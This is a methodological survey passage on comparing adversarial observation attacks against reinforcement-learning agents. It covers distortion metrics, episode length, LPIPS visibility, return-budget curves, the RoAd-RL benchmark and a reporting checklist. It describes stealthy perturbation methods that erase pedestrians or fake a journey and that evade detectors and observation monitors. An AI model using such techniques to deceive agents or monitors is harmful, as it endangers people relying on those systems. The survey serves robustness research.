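Attack B has lower distortion on any given observation, but its average distortion is more than 50 percent higher because it leads the agent into harder situations. Running more episodes would make the averages more precise but would not correct the misleading comparison.

In Nodari's experiments, the tampering rate of one attack depended on how the agent responded to it. The attack hid the report that the agent was in an empty hallway and was designed to stop as soon as the agent produced a different report. The standard agent never left the hallway, so the attack continued for all 500 steps, giving a tampering rate of 100 percent. The reward-shaped agents did leave, so the same attack had a tampering rate of 5 percent and caused no failures.

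Attacks also change the length of the episode. If one attack perturbs every step by 0.5 and makes the agent crash at step 20, its total distortion is 10. If another perturbs every step by 0.3 and the agent crashes at step 200, its total is 60. The first attack needed less tampering before the crash, but each of its perturbations was larger, so its lower total doesn't mean they were harder to see.

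In tasks that end when the agent succeeds, the effect is reversed. Nodari's agents normally finish the two-key task in an average of 65 steps, and they can fail only by running out of time at 500 steps. An attack with a distortion of 0.2 at every step would have a total distortion of 13 if the agent finished as usual and 100 if it failed, so a successful attack would appear almost eight times larger because it made the episode longer.

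Attack frequency has the same weakness. Ten perturbed steps are 50 percent of a 20-step episode and 2 percent of a 500-step one, so a frequency is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

Researchers can remove the effect of episode length by running every attack for the same number of steps. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) let each Pong agent play for 40,000 frames, over as many games as that took, so losing quickly could not shorten the test. The attacks could still lead the agents to different observations.

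### Replayed observations and full episodes

To compare distortions fairly, researchers can record a set of observations and run every attack on each one. Because this replay design keeps the inputs the same, all the methods for comparing attacks on images apply, including success-distortion curves and paired differences. In the example of easy and hard observations, replay would show that attack B needs 10 percent less distortion on any mixture of the two.

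A replay can't measure damage, because the recorded game doesn't respond to the agent's new actions. Recordings of clean games also include few of the situations that an attacked agent gets into, such as a walker that is already falling. One solution is to pool observations from each attack's live episodes and run all the attacks on the whole pool. In the example, if half the pool comes from each attack, the averages are 0.44 for A and 0.40 for B, and the ranking is correct.

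Only full episodes show how much return the agent loses, whether it recovers from a mistake, and whether several changed actions together cause a failure. But when two attacks differ in both distortion and the agent's return, full episodes don't show whether the more damaging attack used better-chosen perturbations or just larger ones.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* deals with this by giving every perturbation the same size. It finds a direction that leads to a nearby decision boundary, then scales the perturbation to a fixed L2 norm κ:

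perturbed observation = s + κ × v / ‖v‖

Here s is the observation and v is the direction. The paper sets κ so that a random perturbation of the same size has little effect on the agent's reward. If the agent does badly under the attack, the direction of the perturbation must be the cause. The distortion at each step is the same for every attack, though the number of steps can differ.

This control discards the distances that minimum-norm attacks compute. The perturbation is larger than necessary on an easy observation and may be too small to change the action on a hard one. Researchers who want to measure both the distance to the boundary and the damage therefore need both a replay and a set of full episodes.

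A simulator also allows a design between the two, in which researchers can save a state in the middle of a game, restore it for each attack and measure the reward lost over the next 20 steps. Every attack starts from the same observation and the games have little time to diverge, but the test doesn't measure damage that appears later.

### Whether norms measure visibility

Researchers usually limit distortion so that the attack goes unnoticed, but a small norm doesn't guarantee this. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compares the Carlini-Wagner attack with simple changes to the agent's input image, such as blurring, slight rotation or a change in perspective. These changes require no access to the agent's network.

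Korkmaz measured visibility with LPIPS, which runs two pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the activity in its internal layers. Earlier research had found that such comparisons match human judgements of similarity well, so a larger LPIPS distance means the pictures should look more different. The loss in the table is the fraction of the possible return that the agent lost, averaged over ten runs.

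| Game | Change | Loss | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Pong | Perspective | 0.996 | 0.014 |
| BankHeist | Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 | 0.066 |
| BankHeist | Perspective | 0.998 | 0.040 |
| BankHeist | Blurring | 0.979 | 0.167 |

In Pong, the two changes did almost exactly the same damage, but Carlini-Wagner's LPIPS distance was 44 times larger. The perspective change had a smaller distance than Carlini-Wagner in all five games tested and did at least as much damage on average. Blurring, another simple change, had a larger distance than Carlini-Wagner in BankHeist and one other game.

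An L2 norm could easily give the opposite ranking, because it compares pixels in fixed positions. Suppose a white paddle, eight pixels high and one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel on a black screen. In each of the four stacked frames, eight pixels turn black and eight turn white, so the L2 norm of the change is √64 = 8. A person might not notice the change, but its L2 norm is larger than 5.3, the maximum possible within an L∞ budget of 8/255.

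The choice of distortion measure also affects which agents look robust. Korkmaz found that brightness changes that barely affected ordinary agents could completely defeat agents trained to resist small-norm perturbations. Blurring was an exception, removing 98 percent of an ordinary agent's return in BankHeist but less than 1 percent of one adversarially trained agent's.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, also reject norm limits but disagree with Korkmaz about the alternative. They argue that rotations and shifts often visibly alter the picture's layout, and that defences can remove some of the other changes. In their driving example, a PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 15/255 adds obvious noise but does not move the pedestrians.

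Sun and colleagues' own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures by gradually removing noise. One version erases the pedestrians from a crossing and keeps the rest of the scene close to the real one. Another shows the car an imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing. They report that SHIFT reduced returns by more than half in various environments and broke the defences they tested.

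They judge stealth in three ways. A perturbed picture should look like one the environment could produce, it should follow plausibly from what the agent saw before, and it should stay close to the true scene. For closeness they define a distortion over the last k steps:

Σ ‖o_i − s_i‖₂ ≤ δ₂, summed over the last k steps

where o_i is what the agent observed, s_i is the true state and δ₂ is a threshold. Because the sum covers a fixed number of steps, it doesn't grow with the length of the episode. In practice they use LPIPS and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure, because their exact definition is hard to compute.

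A single measure of visibility isn't enough, as the imaginary journey shows. A monitor that checks only the agent's observations may find nothing wrong, since each picture follows naturally from the last, but a passenger looking out of the window would notice the problem at once.

He and colleagues use mean squared error and SSIM to compare AAT with other attacks. They report that AAT's perturbations are minimal, while the other attacks produce images that differ noticeably from the originals. Mean squared error is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixels, so for images of the same size it ranks perturbations exactly as the L2 norm does and adds no separate evidence about visibility. AAT's training also penalises the L2 norm directly, which gives AAT an advantage on mean squared error.

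Running a detector tests stealth more directly. He et al. ran two detection methods on 1,000 perturbed observations from each attack and found that AAT evaded them effectively. The result applies only to those two methods, and a defender who knew about AAT could train a new detector on its perturbations.

### Damage at each budget

A return-budget curve plots the agent's average return, instead of the success rate, against the attacker's budget ε. The curve starts at the clean return and usually falls until it reaches the lowest return the attack can force. It can therefore distinguish between two attacks that both change every action, unless both have already reached that minimum, as often happens in Pong.

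Tretschk and colleagues plotted a similar curve for an attacker with its own goal. They trained a network to perturb a Pong agent's observations so that the agent would send the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's side. Their curve shows the attacker's reward, which rises when the attack works. They tested eight agents, each with five random seeds.

The attacker's reward rose as the L2 budget increased from zero to about 0.28. Above about 2.8, the results varied much more between agents. Tretschk and colleagues suggest that training became unstable with such large perturbations. A perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, so the results reflect both how vulnerable the agents were and how well the researchers could train the attacker.

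Researchers normalise the loss of return to compare damage across games, but they use different formulas. Suppose a Pong agent's return is +15 without an attack and −9 with one.

| Formula | Used by | With the attack | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (clean − attacked) / (clean − minimum) | Korkmaz | 0.67 | 0 |
| (maximum − attacked) / (maximum − minimum) | Li and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| (clean − attacked) / (absolute clean return + 1) | Guo and colleagues | 1.50 | 0 |

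Li and colleagues' formula counts points the agent would have lost anyway as damage from the attack. Their Pong agent had an average return of 17.91 before any attack, so an attack with no effect would still score a loss of 0.07. Korkmaz's formula avoids this, but it needs a known minimum return, which many walking tasks don't have. It also compresses differences near total loss. In BankHeist, Carlini-Wagner left the agent with 15 points and the perspective change left it with 1, yet the normalised losses were 0.982 and 0.998. Reporting the raw returns as well lets readers see such differences and apply another formula.

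### What RoAd-RL reports

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) released an open-source library and benchmark for attacks on agents because the field lacked common test procedures. They tested DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) agents in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and in a simulator of motorway driving. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs. They used five budgets from 0 to 0.05 and ran 120 episodes at each budget for every combination of agent, attack and defence.

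The benchmark's main result is the area under the return-budget curve, divided by the area for a clean agent. A value of 1 means no loss of return. Without a defence, the LunarLander DQN agent scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, while the SAC agent scored 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD.

Using the same budgets and code for every attack is better than comparing results from separate papers, but one number per combination doesn't show the shape of the curve. If the researchers computed the area by drawing straight lines between the five budgets, a score of 0.75 could mean that the agent lost about 26 percent of its return at every budget above zero, or that it lost nothing up to 0.025 and everything at 0.05.

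The published results include no success rates, which would help explain why the PPO driving agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence. The agent may be very robust, or it may choose the same action whatever it observes. Measuring how often a large random perturbation changes the agent's action would help distinguish these explanations.

Mohan and colleagues also don't report the distortion each attack actually used. Their PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so unless it starts from a random point, it reaches the full budget on an input only if all ten steps go in the same direction. FGSM moves every input with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. PGD may therefore have done less damage to the DQN agent because its perturbations were smaller.

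The budgets are also not equivalent across agents. Mohan and colleagues limit the L∞ norm for agents with discrete actions and the L2 norm for agents with continuous actions, but they use the same ε values for both. A driving observation has 25 numbers, so an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. The SAC driving agent, which appears to resist all three attacks, was attacked with an L2 budget of only 0.05.

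Dividing by the clean result makes the score unreliable when that result is close to zero. The PPO agent in LunarLander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack with no defence, as if the attacks had helped it, and as low as −16.7 with one of the defences. Mohan and colleagues warn that this agent was weak to begin with and that its high scores don't show robustness.

The library can also compute the average of the worst returns and the rate at which episodes end early, but the published results include neither. They also omit the spread across random seeds, which makes a difference such as 0.793 versus 0.805 hard to judge. The attacks run at every step, so the benchmark doesn't yet test choosing when to attack.

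### What a fair comparison should report

Most of these problems are cheap to avoid, because researchers already have the necessary data when they finish an experiment. A comparison of attacks on agents should report:

- The success criterion, with the number of successes and attempts for both steps and episodes, and the agent's failure rate without an attack.
- The norm, the budget and the distortion each attack actually used, including the median and the largest value at any step.
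- The number of perturbed steps, the total number of steps and the rule for choosing when to attack.
- The distortion each attack needs on one shared set of observations, with failed attempts included and the source of the observations stated.
- Raw returns from full episodes at several budgets, including some at which the attacks do only partial damage, along with the clean return and the minimum possible return where one exists.
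- Results for random noise with the same distortion and attack frequency.
- The number of separately trained agents and different starting states, and how much the results vary between them.
- A measure of visibility or detection, if the researchers claim that the attack is stealthy, and a statement of who or what is supposed to miss it.
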